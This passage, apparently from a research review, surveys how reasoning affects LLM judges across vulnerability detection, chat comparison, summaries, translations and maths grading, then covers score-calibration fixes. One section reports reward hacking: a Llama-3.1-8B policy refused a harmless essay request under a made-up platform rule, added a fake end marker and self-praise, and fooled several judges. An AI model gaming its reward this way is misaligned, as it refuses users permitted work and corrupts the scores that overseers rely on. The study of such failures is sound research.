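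A sensitive judge would answer "vulnerable" much more often for vulnerable functions than for safe ones. The models' gaps ranged from 5 to 11 points without reasoning and from 3 to 7 points with it. Reasoning mainly changed how often the models answered "vulnerable" overall. Qwen3-8B's $d'$ fell from 0.28 to 0.16, while its criterion moved from −0.46 to 0.10, a shift from favouring "vulnerable" to slightly favouring "safe".

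Huang and colleagues argue that models drift toward "safe" because a model that can't build a complete argument leading to the flaw labels the code safe by default. This fits the drop in the share of vulnerable functions the models caught. But a model that reported a flaw only after completing a sound argument should rarely raise a false alarm, and these models still flagged 40% to 54% of the patched functions. DeepSeek-Coder flagged more patched functions with reasoning than without, so it showed no general drift toward "safe".

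The errors in the traces suggest that many of the arguments were complete but wrong. Huang and colleagues had another language model sort the errors into eight types. For Qwen2.5-Coder in one set-up, misread control flow accounted for 32.0% of false alarms but 6.1% of missed vulnerabilities. Mistakes about what library functions do accounted for 17.7% and 5.2%, respectively. When models missed real flaws, they more often confused types of vulnerability or misjudged code in which several processes run at once.

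Reasoning had an advantage over one form of direct training. Huang and colleagues also trained the models on vulnerable functions paired with unrelated safe ones, then tested them on vulnerable and patched functions. The Llama model trained to answer directly flagged 96.98% of the vulnerable functions but also 94.38% of the patched ones. It had apparently learned to recognise the sort of code that tends to contain flaws rather than the flaws themselves. With reasoning, Llama flagged 69.41% of the vulnerable functions and 64.60% of the patched ones, so it was less biased towards flagging code, but the gap was still less than 5 points.

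Direct judgement had little advantage on the smallest differences. In a further test, Huang and colleagues grouped the pairs by similarity. On the most similar pairs, where the patch changed very little, Qwen3-8B was right 53.8% of the time without reasoning and 53.2% with it, neither much better than guessing. On the least similar pairs in the test, it was right 64.1% of the time without reasoning and 55.8% with it. Direct judgement seems to have gained most from larger edits, where surface features might help.

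### Why reasoning helps less with security flaws

Incorrect labels could make any judge look insensitive. Researchers usually assume that the old version of a function is vulnerable if a later security fix changed it, but a fix can also change harmless functions. Huang and colleagues report only that label accuracy exceeds 50% in each of the three datasets they combined. In SCRBench, a failed test proves that a pair labeled non-equivalent really differs.

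But label noise can't fully explain the results. If only half of the functions labelled vulnerable really were, a perfect judge would still flag about 50% of that group and none of the patched functions, a gap of 50 points. The largest gap in the table above is 11 points. Noise in the test labels also affects direct and reasoning judges alike, so noise alone wouldn't explain why one does worse than the other.

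However, noise may do more damage in training. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write the reasoning traces from which their models learned. They gave it each function's label, the type of vulnerability and the developer's description of the fix. If a harmless function was labelled "vulnerable", GPT-5.4 would have had to justify a flaw that didn't exist. Even when the label was right, the trace could rely on facts that the smaller model would not have at test time. Training on such traces could teach a model to write confident explanations without the evidence for them.

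A function may be safe only because other code checks its input first, so a judge that sees the function alone has to guess whether such a check exists. PySecDB's changes also came without the rest of the project, whereas every SCRBench program is self-contained.

Systems that supply more information do better on pairs of vulnerable and patched code, though the reason isn't clear. *PrimeVul* is a common test set of such pairs. According to *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), GPT-4 with a chain of thought had a pair accuracy of 12.94% on PrimeVul in 2024, about half what random guessing would give.

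*AEGIS* (2026), a system that follows a graph of how data and control move through the code, got 122 of 435 pairs right, or 28%. An earlier graph-based system got only 28 pairs right, so using a graph doesn't guarantee a good result. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports 40% for a system in which several models debate. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* reports 64% on the same 435 pairs for a system that first writes out how the code is supposed to behave. These systems differ from a single judge in many ways besides context, including how much reasoning they do.

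Ugare and Chandra tested the effect of context more cleanly, though not on security flaws, and found that it helped much less than requiring the models to trace the tests. Context may therefore be necessary in many cases, but a model also has to identify the relevant parts of it.

Poor reasoning is also part of the problem. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), fewer than 30% of model responses contained correct reasoning about both the vulnerable and the patched version of the same code. Models often gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. Telling them which class of vulnerability to look for generally improved their reasoning, especially in the stronger models.

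That last result points to an important difference between comparing two items and judging one. In an equivalence task, as in other pairwise judging, the model can see where the two items differ and only has to work out the consequences. A judge that sees a single function has to consider every possible flaw before tracing any. GPT-4o had a similar problem with the vehicles and their licence plates, where it reasoned well only after the prompt specified what to check.

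Reasoning may not help with a vague question, even when the model sees both versions of a program. It lowered accuracy on PySecDB, which shows the old and new lines together. The task there is to decide whether the change fixes a security flaw, and following a single input through the code may not settle that.

Miceli Barone and colleagues designed a game with a more precise task. One model edits a program, and another has to find an input for which the two versions behave differently. Software then runs both versions to check the answer. GPT-4o-mini lost almost nine points on PySecDB when it reasoned, but it also wrote out its reasoning in this game and did well. Before any further training, it found a valid input for 88.37% of the pairs made from programs held out of that training.

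## Why studies of reasoning judges disagree about text quality

In that game, software could confirm that an input made two programs behave differently, but it can't confirm that one summary is better than another. So researchers compare a judge's answers with human ratings or a stronger model's answers, and their results conflict.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues found that turning on thinking greatly improved how small Qwen3 models compared chatbot responses. Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), also found that reasoning helped the Qwen3 judges they used to train other models. But in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (2025), Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues found that most of the reasoning models they tested rated summaries and translations less accurately than similar models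 without reasoning. *Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026), which studies the grading of competition mathematics, reports that free reasoning made no significant difference to accuracy and often made the grades less consistent.

| Study | Judges | Task | Answer used | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3 at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, thinking on or off | Picking the better of two responses | Written verdict, in both orders | 4B model: +18.7 points on hard chat pairs, +1.0 on easy ones |
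| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 from 1.7B to 14B, with and without reasoning | Scoring responses from 0 to 9, or comparing two | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | 8B model, comparing two: +5.2 points before fine-tuning, +4.8 after |
| Larionov and colleagues | Four pairs of related open models; o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | Scoring summaries and translations | Written score, or a score based on listed errors | Average correlation on summaries: −0.04 to −0.06 for the open pairs, −0.01 for o3-mini |
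| *Rethinking LLM Judges* | Five models, including DeepSeek-R1 | Grading solutions to competition problems | Correlation with human grades | Free reasoning: no significant change. Structured reasoning: often better |

Some of these rows are better evidence about reasoning itself than others. Jayarao and colleagues compared the same model weights with thinking on and off. Larionov and colleagues compared models such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share an origin but were trained differently, and they could only presume that GPT-4o-mini was a fair counterpart to o3-mini.

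### Small judges that improve when they think

Jayarao and colleagues used RewardBench and showed each pair of responses in both orders. These are the accuracies with thinking off and on:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
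| Mathematics and code | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

The 4B model judged 22.5% of the hard chat pairs correctly with thinking on but not off, and 4.0% correctly with thinking off but not on. In a smaller test in several languages, thinking again made no difference on easy chat but raised accuracy on hard chat from 56.5% to 67.3%.

Part of the gain came from reduced position bias. The 4B model gave the same verdict in both orders for 72.8% of hard chat pairs without thinking and 80.0% with it. A verdict that changes with the order is right in exactly one of the two orders, so these figures also give a rough estimate of how often the model was wrong in both. That share fell from about 26% to about 11%, so thinking also corrected many errors unrelated to order.

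Extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement either. Combining three direct samples raised the 4B model's score on hard chat by only 1.6 points. Giving the direct judge a good reference answer raised the score by 10.3 points, a little over half the gain from thinking.

The two responses in a hard pair may differ widely in quality. RewardBench takes most of its hard pairs from LLMBar, a test set in which one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it but often looks more polished. A judge can catch the departure by rereading the instruction and checking each response against it. Judging these pairs is therefore more like spotting the wrong date in the bridge summary than choosing between two essays of nearly equal merit.

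On safety, a direct judge with a written rubric beat a thinking judge without one, 95.3% to 87.7% with 4B models and 84.5% to 71.7% with 1.7B models. The rubrics stated what a proper refusal contains and penalised refusals of harmless requests. Longer reasoning can't determine which refusal policy applies if the policy was never specified.

Liu and colleagues found that training can replace much of what reasoning adds. They treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as correct and measured agreement with them on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Qwen3-14B scored 41.7 when it judged directly without special training, and 87.8 after training on gpt-oss-120b's scores. Reasoning judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces as well as its scores reached 89.3 with 8 billion parameters and 85.9 with 4 billion.

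Judges trained on longer traces agreed more with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers trained three versions of the 8B judge on traces that gpt-oss-120b wrote at low, medium and high effort. Agreement was 79.9 with traces averaging 43 tokens, 86.0 with 200 tokens and 89.3 with 982. The judge trained on the shortest traces agreed less with gpt-oss-120b than the 14B direct judge did. However, the scores treated as correct came from gpt-oss-120b at high effort, which gave an advantage to the judge trained on its longest traces.

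### Higher scores without better answers

Developers often use a judge's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the model in training, called the policy, more likely to write high-scoring responses. Small errors in the judge can then have large effects, because the policy tries many responses and learns whatever earns a high score. Liu and colleagues trained three policies this way, using the mean score as the reward for both direct and reasoning judges.

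Policies trained with direct judges learned to exploit their judge's flaws, which researchers call reward hacking. Most earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger direct judges only delayed the reward hacking. When policies were trained with reasoning judges, their scores rose from both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b, so they appeared to have improved.

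Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy and found the same trick in all of them. In one case, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model refused, claiming that the platform's rules banned essays. It then wrote a marker for the end of the response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a rule that forbade exactly this request. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to target the trick, but the trick still worked on it.

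The trick also worked on other judges. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which ranked this small model above Gemini 2.5. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge used similar tricks and scored about as well as OpenAI's o3.

The likely explanation is that the reasoning judges had copied gpt-oss-120b so closely that they shared its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without gpt-oss-120b's traces, the policies again scored well only with their own judge. A direct judge given rubrics from gpt-oss-120b had the same problem, although its agreement of 89.7 was slightly higher than that of the best reasoning judge. Agreement on ordinary responses is therefore a poor predictor of how a judge will handle responses written to exploit it.

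Using a model's judgments as the correct answers is especially risky for subjective qualities. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models with and without reasoning. A panel of judge models preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred it 55.2% of the time. All five judge configurations shared this strong preference, so their agreement was no sign that they were right. If such a panel had set the correct answers, a judge with the same bias would have seemed almost perfectly accurate.

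### Summaries and translations

Larionov and colleagues compared the models' scores with human ratings. People had rated the summaries separately for consistency (whether the facts match the article), relevance (whether the summary selects the important points), coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and fluency (how well each sentence reads). This table shows how the correlation with human ratings changed from the model without reasoning to its reasoning counterpart. The last row covers English-to-German translations.

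| | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-Llama-70B | R1-Qwen-32B | R1-Llama-8B | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | +0.234 | −0.065 | +0.091 | −0.061 | −0.188 |
| Relevance | −0.143 | −0.115 | −0.100 | −0.236 | −0.059 |
| Coherence | −0.081 | −0.107 | −0.079 | +0.027 | +0.161 |
| Fluency | −0.199 | +0.046 | −0.067 | +0.054 | +0.048 |
| English–German | −0.126 | −0.169 | −0.133 | −0.166 | +0.167 |

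Relevance is the only quality on which every reasoning model did worse. Judging it means weighing the points in an article against one another. Consistency is much easier to check in steps, but only DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Qwen-32B improved on it, while the other three got worse. The reasoning models also tended to write longer traces about texts they scored low, possibly because they spent much of the trace listing faults.

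In the translation tests, every model had to list the errors in a translation and rate their severity, so even the models without a thinking mode wrote out some analysis first. The results therefore do not strictly compare reasoning with direct judgement. The reasoning models' losses suggest that long free-form reasoning before this list can hurt performance, or that the training behind R1 made these models worse at the task.

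The results for o3-mini favour the second explanation, because its effort setting varies the amount of reasoning while the model stays the same. Raising the effort from low to high increased its correlation with human ratings of translations from 0.471 to 0.577 for English–German and from 0.491 to 0.568 for Chinese–English. The correlation barely changed for Hebrew–English translations or for summaries.

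None of this mattered much for ranking whole translation systems. Every model's accuracy at deciding which of two systems was better was between 0.904 and 0.944, and no reasoning model differed from its counterpart by more than 0.024. Averaging over many translations cancels much of the error in individual scores, so a study that reports only system rankings could miss a large loss of sensitivity.

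### Partial credit in mathematics

*Rethinking LLM Judges* found no significant benefit from letting models reason freely when grading two sets of human-graded competition mathematics solutions, even though a proof consists of steps that a judge can check one at a time. Prompts that limited the reasoning to set steps restored the consistency lost with free reasoning, and often brought the grades closer to human ones than scoring without any chain of thought. Models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, benefited most from these prompts.

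The most reliable method was what the paper calls comparative prompting, in which the judge explicitly compares the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass. Its correlation with human grades ranked in the top three for all five models and first for three of them. It beat more elaborate procedures, including G-Eval and a debate between models.

These results are compatible with the 19-point gain on mathematics and code in RewardBench because the tasks are different. In RewardBench, the judge has to pick the correct solution, and one decisive mistake is enough to rule a solution out. A grader also has to decide how many points to deduct for the mistake, as with the wrong date in the bridge summary. Free reasoning may help the grader find the mistake but leave the deduction as arbitrary as before.

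Errors by current models fit this distinction. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models reason and then grade 224 answers from real high-school examinations. They examined 64 cases in which Gemini 3 Pro's grade was at least two points from the expert's. In 26 of these, the model and the expert disagreed about how severe an error was, and the model often gave partial credit for logic that wasn't there. Under the same prompt, the models' mean squared error ranged from 2.67 for Qwen 3.5 Plus to 7.57 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Two human graders differed by only 0.18 on a sample of 50 answers, so an ambiguous rubric can't be the main cause.

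Even expert graders disagree by a point or two on harder material. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted subtle errors into correct olympiad proofs, meant to lower the grade by a chosen number of points out of seven. Two experts gave the same grade to 58% of the 48 resulting solutions and were within two points of each other on 94%. None of the 20 models tested, most with thinking on, agreed with the expert grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

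Ospanov and colleagues improved the grades with a more structured method. The model writes a justification for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then judges how fair each one is and makes more attempts at the grades that look most promising. Agreement with the experts rose by 26.4% relative to an earlier grading system. The method makes the model consider grades that a single reasoning trace might never reach, though the repeated attempts may account for some of the improvement.

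Structure doesn't always help. RAND, a research organisation, found in tests of automated grading that using one rubric for the whole answer worked better than judging each criterion separately. *Mixture of Graders* compared 13 ways of grading mathematics and found that none was best throughout. For 76% of problems, the method that proved best in hindsight differed from the best method overall. This figure exaggerates how much a grader could gain by switching methods, because even if all 13 were equally good and differed only by luck, it would be about 92%.

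### Noticing a flaw without using it

A trace can contain the right observation without changing the verdict, as in the reranker's trace about the jammed finger. Pradhan and Goley (2026) studied this in *Trust, but Don't Verify* with six models. Each model read a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention, and then gave its own estimate. Pradhan and Goley measured how far one source moved the estimate towards its figure, from 0 for no influence to 1 for complete acceptance.

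The models distinguished plausible methods from specious ones, and a source that described its work in technical jargon from the wrong field had almost no influence on them. But they largely accepted claims from a source that described a plausible method and reported impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400 people. Across the three scenarios, the source's influence on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Yet Opus identified the impossible margin every time when it reviewed the same claim by itself.

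Written reasoning didn't close this gap. In the customer-retention scenario, Opus questioned the statistic in 15.4% of its traces and still endorsed the source in 65% of those. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious but still gave the source significant weight. A general instruction to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically had no meaningful effect. Adding that instruction is a weaker test than turning on a thinking mode, because the models were already writing traces.

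A checklist of the exact statistical checks did change the estimates. It cut the influence of impossible statistics on Opus from 0.67 to 0.28, but also cut that of valid statistics from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley conclude that even the checklist produced only "blanket skepticism", but their figures suggest that it made Opus better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones as well as more cautious. The gap in influence between the two grew from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus, and it grew for all six models. As with the licence plates, the model could use the information once it was told what to look for.

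### Some judges use only a few scores

How coarse a reasoning judge's scores are depends heavily on the model. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had four reasoning models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The two gpt-oss judges used most of the scale, while the two Qwen3 judges gave mostly scores near 10. This was especially true of the larger Qwen3 judge, Qwen3-235B, although it wrote about 12,000 tokens per judgement, compared with about 2,900 for gpt-oss-120b. Reasoning evidently doesn't always make scores coarse, but even long reasoning doesn't guarantee finely graded ones.

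Despite the crowding of its scores, Qwen3-235B separated correct from incorrect solutions about as well as the gpt-oss models. Its AUROC was 0.695, between 0.690 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.714 for gpt-oss-120b. Each judge had scored every solution 64 times, and averaging would have preserved small differences in how often a solution got a 10 instead of a 9. Qwen3-235B was worse at picking a single best solution, and its top-ranked solution was correct for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 72.1% for gpt-oss-20b.

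A judge can use only a few of the scores on a scale even when nobody asks it to reason. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had 26 models grade 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination in half-point steps from 0 to 10, without asking for step-by-step reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every answer either 3.5 or 7.5, in effect a fail or a pass. Its explanations were coherent legal analyses, so it had analysed the answers in more detail than its scores showed. The other judges had the same instructions and scale, and the three that the researchers studied most closely used many scores in between.

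### Current models with more and less reasoning

The newest comparisons mostly vary the amount of reasoning instead of switching it off. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tested models as judges of how well AI agents carry out computer tasks. Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol generally judged better at higher reasoning effort, but some did better with no reasoning than with a little. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that a low setting may cut off the model's reasoning too early. More effort also made two models worse at judging whether a step was feasible, because they became too optimistic.

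*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared low reasoning effort with the default setting and found no difference in accuracy or leniency. But the judges classified 96.5% of responses correctly on average, so extra reasoning had few errors left to correct. The choice of model mattered far more. On ambiguous items, two judges that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

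Comparisons with a "default" setting are also hard to interpret because the default varies. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the default was medium reasoning effort for the OpenAI and Google judges in that study but high effort for DeepSeek's model on the company's own service.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* compared five models' moral judgements with thinking on and off. Thinking made three of the models more consistent when demographic details changed, and made none less consistent. This doesn't show whether the models notice small differences that matter.

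### Which explanations fit the conflict

Model size explains some of the variation but not the whole disagreement. In three Qwen3 models of increasing size, thinking added 2, 14 and 19 points on hard chat, which suggests that a judge has to be good enough at reasoning to benefit. On easy chat, the gain shrank from 19 points to 1 because the larger models made few errors even without thinking. But in the study of summaries, reasoning models did worse on average at every size from 8 billion to over 600 billion parameters.

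The pairwise format is easier to test as an explanation, because Liu and colleagues used both formats with the same family of models. The untrained Qwen3 judges generally agreed more with gpt-oss-120b when they reasoned, whether they compared two responses or scored them one at a time. (The exception was the 1.7B model, which often skipped its reasoning.) Reasoning can therefore help without a pairwise format. Liu and colleagues measured the gains in each format on different scales, so their results can't show which format benefits more.

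Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that reasoning will make it a better judge, since DeepSeek-R1 had such training and still did worse than DeepSeek-V3 at judging most qualities of a summary. Training may still explain why Qwen3 gained so much on RewardBench, while the older judges that Wang and colleagues tested on it often lost accuracy after a short prompted explanation. But those judges also wrote much shorter traces, and no study here gives the same model both short prompted explanations and long trained ones on the same texts, so the data can't separate the effect of training from that of length. The poor results with 43-token traces and with low effort in *OSWorld-Pro* make length a plausible explanation, since a judge that writes a brief trace can settle on a verdict before it has checked much.

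The best-supported explanation is that reasoning helps most when the judge can check something definite. For Qwen3-4B, thinking removed 83% of the errors on mathematics and code, 47% on hard chat, 22% on safety and 20% on easy chat. These percentages account for the different number of errors in each category at the start, and the weights, format and way of reading the verdict were the same throughout. All five reasoning models also got worse at judging the relevance of summaries, which fits this explanation. However, three of the five got worse at judging factual consistency too, so having something definite to check does not guarantee that reasoning will help.

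Partial credit shows that tasks don't divide neatly into checkable and subjective ones. In three of the bar-exam answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points, while the other two gave them 6 to 8. The three main judge models all identified the missing section and gave scores between 5.5 and 7. The grading rules didn't specify how many points to deduct for the omission, so more reasoning could not have revealed a correct score.

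It is harder to tell whether the size of the quality gap matters. Reasoning helped more on the hard chat pairs than on the easy ones, but the hard pairs also tend to contain a definite failure to follow the instruction. Separating the effect of gap size from the effect of these failures would require pairs that differ in a single quality, such as fluency, by amounts that people have rated. None of the four main studies reports results for such pairs.

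The studies may conflict partly because researchers read the judges' answers in different ways. Jayarao and colleagues counted written verdicts. These can improve even if thinking erases weak preferences from the score distribution, as GPT-4o's written scores did for Wang and colleagues. The two sets of results on RewardBench therefore conflict less than they seem to. The losses on summaries need another explanation, because those judges also wrote out their scores.

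## Ways to reason first and still give graded scores

A judge that reasons before it answers can give the same score to items that differ in degree, and its scores can be as extreme when it is wrong as when it is right. The simplest fix is to take the mean of the judge's score distribution instead of the mode. Wang and colleagues found the mean more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. But the distribution may have very little spread after a single reasoning trace, which limits how much the mean can help. Other fixes therefore add information from outside that trace or train the judge to keep its scores graded.

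### Averaging over several traces

Averaging is a repair for lost degree. The judge writes $K$ traces for the same item, and the software averages the scores that follow them:

$$\bar{s}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(x, z_k), \qquad z_k \sim p(z \mid x)$$

Here $s(x, z_k)$ is the score the judge gives item $x$ after writing trace $z_k$. As $K$ grows, the result approaches the mean over every trace the judge could write.

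Self-consistency usually means taking a majority vote over several reasoning traces, which works well when a question has one correct answer but doesn't show how strongly the traces favor that answer. Suppose a judge's traces conclude "true" 60% of the time for one passage and 80% of the time for a better one. If "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0, the averages over many traces approach 0.6 and 0.8, but a majority vote gives "true" for both. Averaging even a few traces helps. With one trace per passage, the judge ranks the better passage higher 32% of the time and ties the two 56% of the time. With eight traces each, the average ranks the better passage higher 73% of the time, ties them 15% and gets the order wrong 12%.

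Jedidi and colleagues averaged the scores from eight traces of their 7B reasoning reranker. This raised NDCG@10 by 1.8 points on MS MARCO, to 59.2, and by 2.9 points on BRIGHT, to 30.7. On one set, about 20% of the averaged scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with almost none from a single trace. The yes-or-no verdicts also improved slightly on four of the five MS MARCO sets, so the finer gradation in scores may not explain the whole gain.

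The direct reranker still scored higher, at 62.4 and 31.0. With reasoning switched off, the reasoning reranker scored 58.8 and 30.8 in a single pass, about the same as it did with eight traces.

A developer can instead do the averaging once, while preparing training data. In *ERank*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B score each passage several times. They averaged the scores and kept the reasoning trace whose score was closest to the average as a training example. In a test on 512 queries, this raised NDCG@10 from 63.5 with one trace per passage to 65.6 with three and 67.4 with ten. They used three to limit computation.

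### Combining the direct and reasoned scores

If a direct judgement is better at ranking and a reasoned one is better at deciding, averaging their scores might keep both advantages. Chegini and colleagues tested an equally weighted average on hallucination detection. At a false-positive rate of 1%, QwQ-32B caught 79.2% of the unfaithful answers in CovidQA with the combined score, 70.6% with reasoning alone and 26.6% without reasoning. They report that the combined score matched or beat the better of the two modes across their hallucination datasets.

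If the reasoned score is always 0.99 or 0.01, an item with 0.99 has a higher combined score than an item with 0.01 unless its direct score is more than 0.98 lower. The reasoned score therefore splits the items into two groups, and the direct score orders the items within each group. This breaks ties and also helps with confident errors. A false alarm with a reasoned score of 0.99 drops towards the bottom of its group if its direct score is low, so a strict threshold can exclude it while keeping most of the correct detections.

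The extra direct pass takes little compute compared with a reasoning trace. But Chegini and colleagues didn't compare the combination with an average of two reasoned scores, so part of the gain could come from just having a second score.

Averaging scores from different judge models is less reliable. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used several judges to reward a small model in reinforcement learning, and a plain average of the scores did no better than the best single judge. Their own method uses token probabilities to give confident judges more weight, and it discards responses on which the judges strongly disagree. It beat each individual judge on two benchmarks. Weighting judges by confidence could be risky with reasoning judges, whose token probabilities can be close to 1 even when they are wrong.

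### Asking the judge how sure it is

Developers can also prompt a model to be more cautious. Chegini and colleagues told safety classifiers to answer "unsafe" only if their confidence reached a set threshold, which ranged from 60% to 99%. With reasoning on, a 90% threshold raised recall on ToxicChat at a 1% false positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, another open reasoning model. The instruction helped direct judgement less, but direct judgement still had better recall overall.

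With graded scores, a user could get the same caution by raising the threshold. Polarised scores leave no useful threshold to choose, so the caution has to affect the verdict the trace reaches. The instruction therefore mainly addresses confident false alarms, and it doesn't separate two harmful messages that both still get 0.99. It requires one line in the prompt, plus some labelled examples for choosing the level of caution.

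Asking the judge to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 works less well. These are QwQ-32B's recall figures at 1% false positives on some of the nine safety sets:

| | Token probability, direct | Token probability, with reasoning | Stated confidence, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation data | 23.2% | 6.7% | 29.0% |
| ToxicChat | 46.8% | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| XSTest | 94.9% | 73.1% | 42.3% |
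| BeaverTails | 20.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Average of all nine sets | 30.6% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

When the judge reasons first, stated confidence performs much less predictably than token probability. It was better on three of the nine sets and caught nothing on four. Chegini and colleagues attribute the failures to the coarseness of the stated numbers. The two kinds of score mostly ranked the items in a similar order, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. But if the judge gives more than 1% of the safe messages its highest stated figure, the threshold has to be above that figure, and the judge catches nothing.

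### Asking for a grade instead of a verdict

Another fix is to let the judge give a grade instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Cai and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B, without further training. When the model reasoned and then answered yes or no, it scored 20.8 on BRIGHT and 60.9 on web-search queries from MS MARCO. Grading from 0 to 3 raised the scores to 22.7 and 64.1, and grading from 0 to 10 raised them to 23.2 and 66.1. Most of the improvement came from going from two options to four. The comparison didn't include a judge that answers without reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the original loss the grades recovered.

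The formula for the final score may have reduced accuracy somewhat. It multiplied the written grade by its probability, so a 6 with a probability of 0.99 comes to 5.94 and outranks a 7 with a probability of 0.8, which comes to 5.6. Uncertainty between 7 and 8 should raise a passage's score, but this formula lowers it. The mean score would not have this problem.

*Beyond Polarization* found that training on relevance grades from Gemini 3 Pro was not enough to close the gap either. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also had one model write the trace and a second model read the query, passage and trace, then output only the label. This raised the reasoning rerankers' scores in eight of nine comparisons, but direct rerankers still led in all nine, by 0.4 to 7.9 points. The second model could still copy the trace's conclusion.

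### Training on the expected score

The usual training loss treats scores as unrelated words. If the correct score is 1, a judge that puts too much probability on 5 gets the same penalty as one that puts it on 2. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, add a term that depends on the distance between scores:

$$\ell = \lambda\Big(\sum_{y=1}^{5} y\, p(y \mid x, z) - y^{*}\Big)^{2} - \log p(z, y^{*} \mid x)$$

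The sum is the judge's mean score after trace $z$, and $y^{*}$ is the reference score, which can come from a person. In the experiments, GPT-4 supplied the training scores. The second term is the ordinary loss, which trains the model to write the trace and the score. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the main experiments.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from traces written by GPT-4. It then writes its own trace for every training example, and the researchers replace the score it gives with the original reference score. In the second stage, they start again from the untrained model and train it on these new examples.

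They removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the average correlation with reference scores on four test sets, for judges based on Mistral-7B:

| Traces used in training | Loss on the score | Score read from the judge | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | Ordinary | Written | 0.488 |
| None (direct) | Squared error | Mean | 0.623 |
| GPT-4's | Ordinary | Written | 0.557 |
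| GPT-4's | Both | Mean | 0.556 |
| The model's own | Ordinary | Written | 0.521 |
| The model's own | Ordinary | Mean | 0.617 |
| The model's own (full TRACT) | Both | Mean | 0.650 |
| The model's own, continuing from the first-stage model | Both | Mean | 0.515 |

Among judges trained on their own traces, reading the mean instead of the written score raised the correlation from 0.521 to 0.617, and the new loss added another 0.033. Starting the second stage from the untrained model mattered more, since continuing from the first-stage model gave only 0.515. The full method beat the direct judge trained with squared error by only 0.027. Most of that lead came from MT-Bench, a set of only 320 responses, where the correlation was 0.555 with reasoning and 0.483 without. On Feedback Bench, which most resembles the training data, the two judges did equally well. TRACT therefore shows that a judge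 can reason first and still give graded scores, but the reasoning itself helped only a little.

The choice of traces mattered more. With GPT-4's traces, the reasoning judge did worse than the direct one even with the new loss. Chiang and colleagues attribute this to the judge learning to score after GPT-4's traces but having to score after its own. On the training data, the first-stage model's typical error was 0.12 points after GPT-4's traces and 0.63 after its own. The final model, which had learned from the first-stage model's traces, had an error of 0.45 after both those traces and its own.

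Another reason may be that GPT-4's traces nearly always lead to the reference score, so a model can learn to copy their conclusions. The model's own traces are sometimes wrong, but training still pairs them with the original reference score. To keep its loss low, the model has to learn how much weight to give a trace and leave some probability on scores other than the one the trace reaches.

This could explain part of the poor results for reasoning rerankers, which learned from traces by DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini. It fits the finding that reinforcement learning, which trains a reranker on its own traces, removed about two thirds of their deficit. Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training methods aimed at continuous scores or rankings as possible repairs.

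### Rewarding traces for the scores they lead to

TRACT treats every trace the model wrote as a good example. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, use reinforcement learning to favour the traces that lead to better scores. The model writes several traces for each item, and the main part of the reward for each is

$$r(z) = -\big(\hat{y}(x, z) - y^{*}\big)^{2}$$

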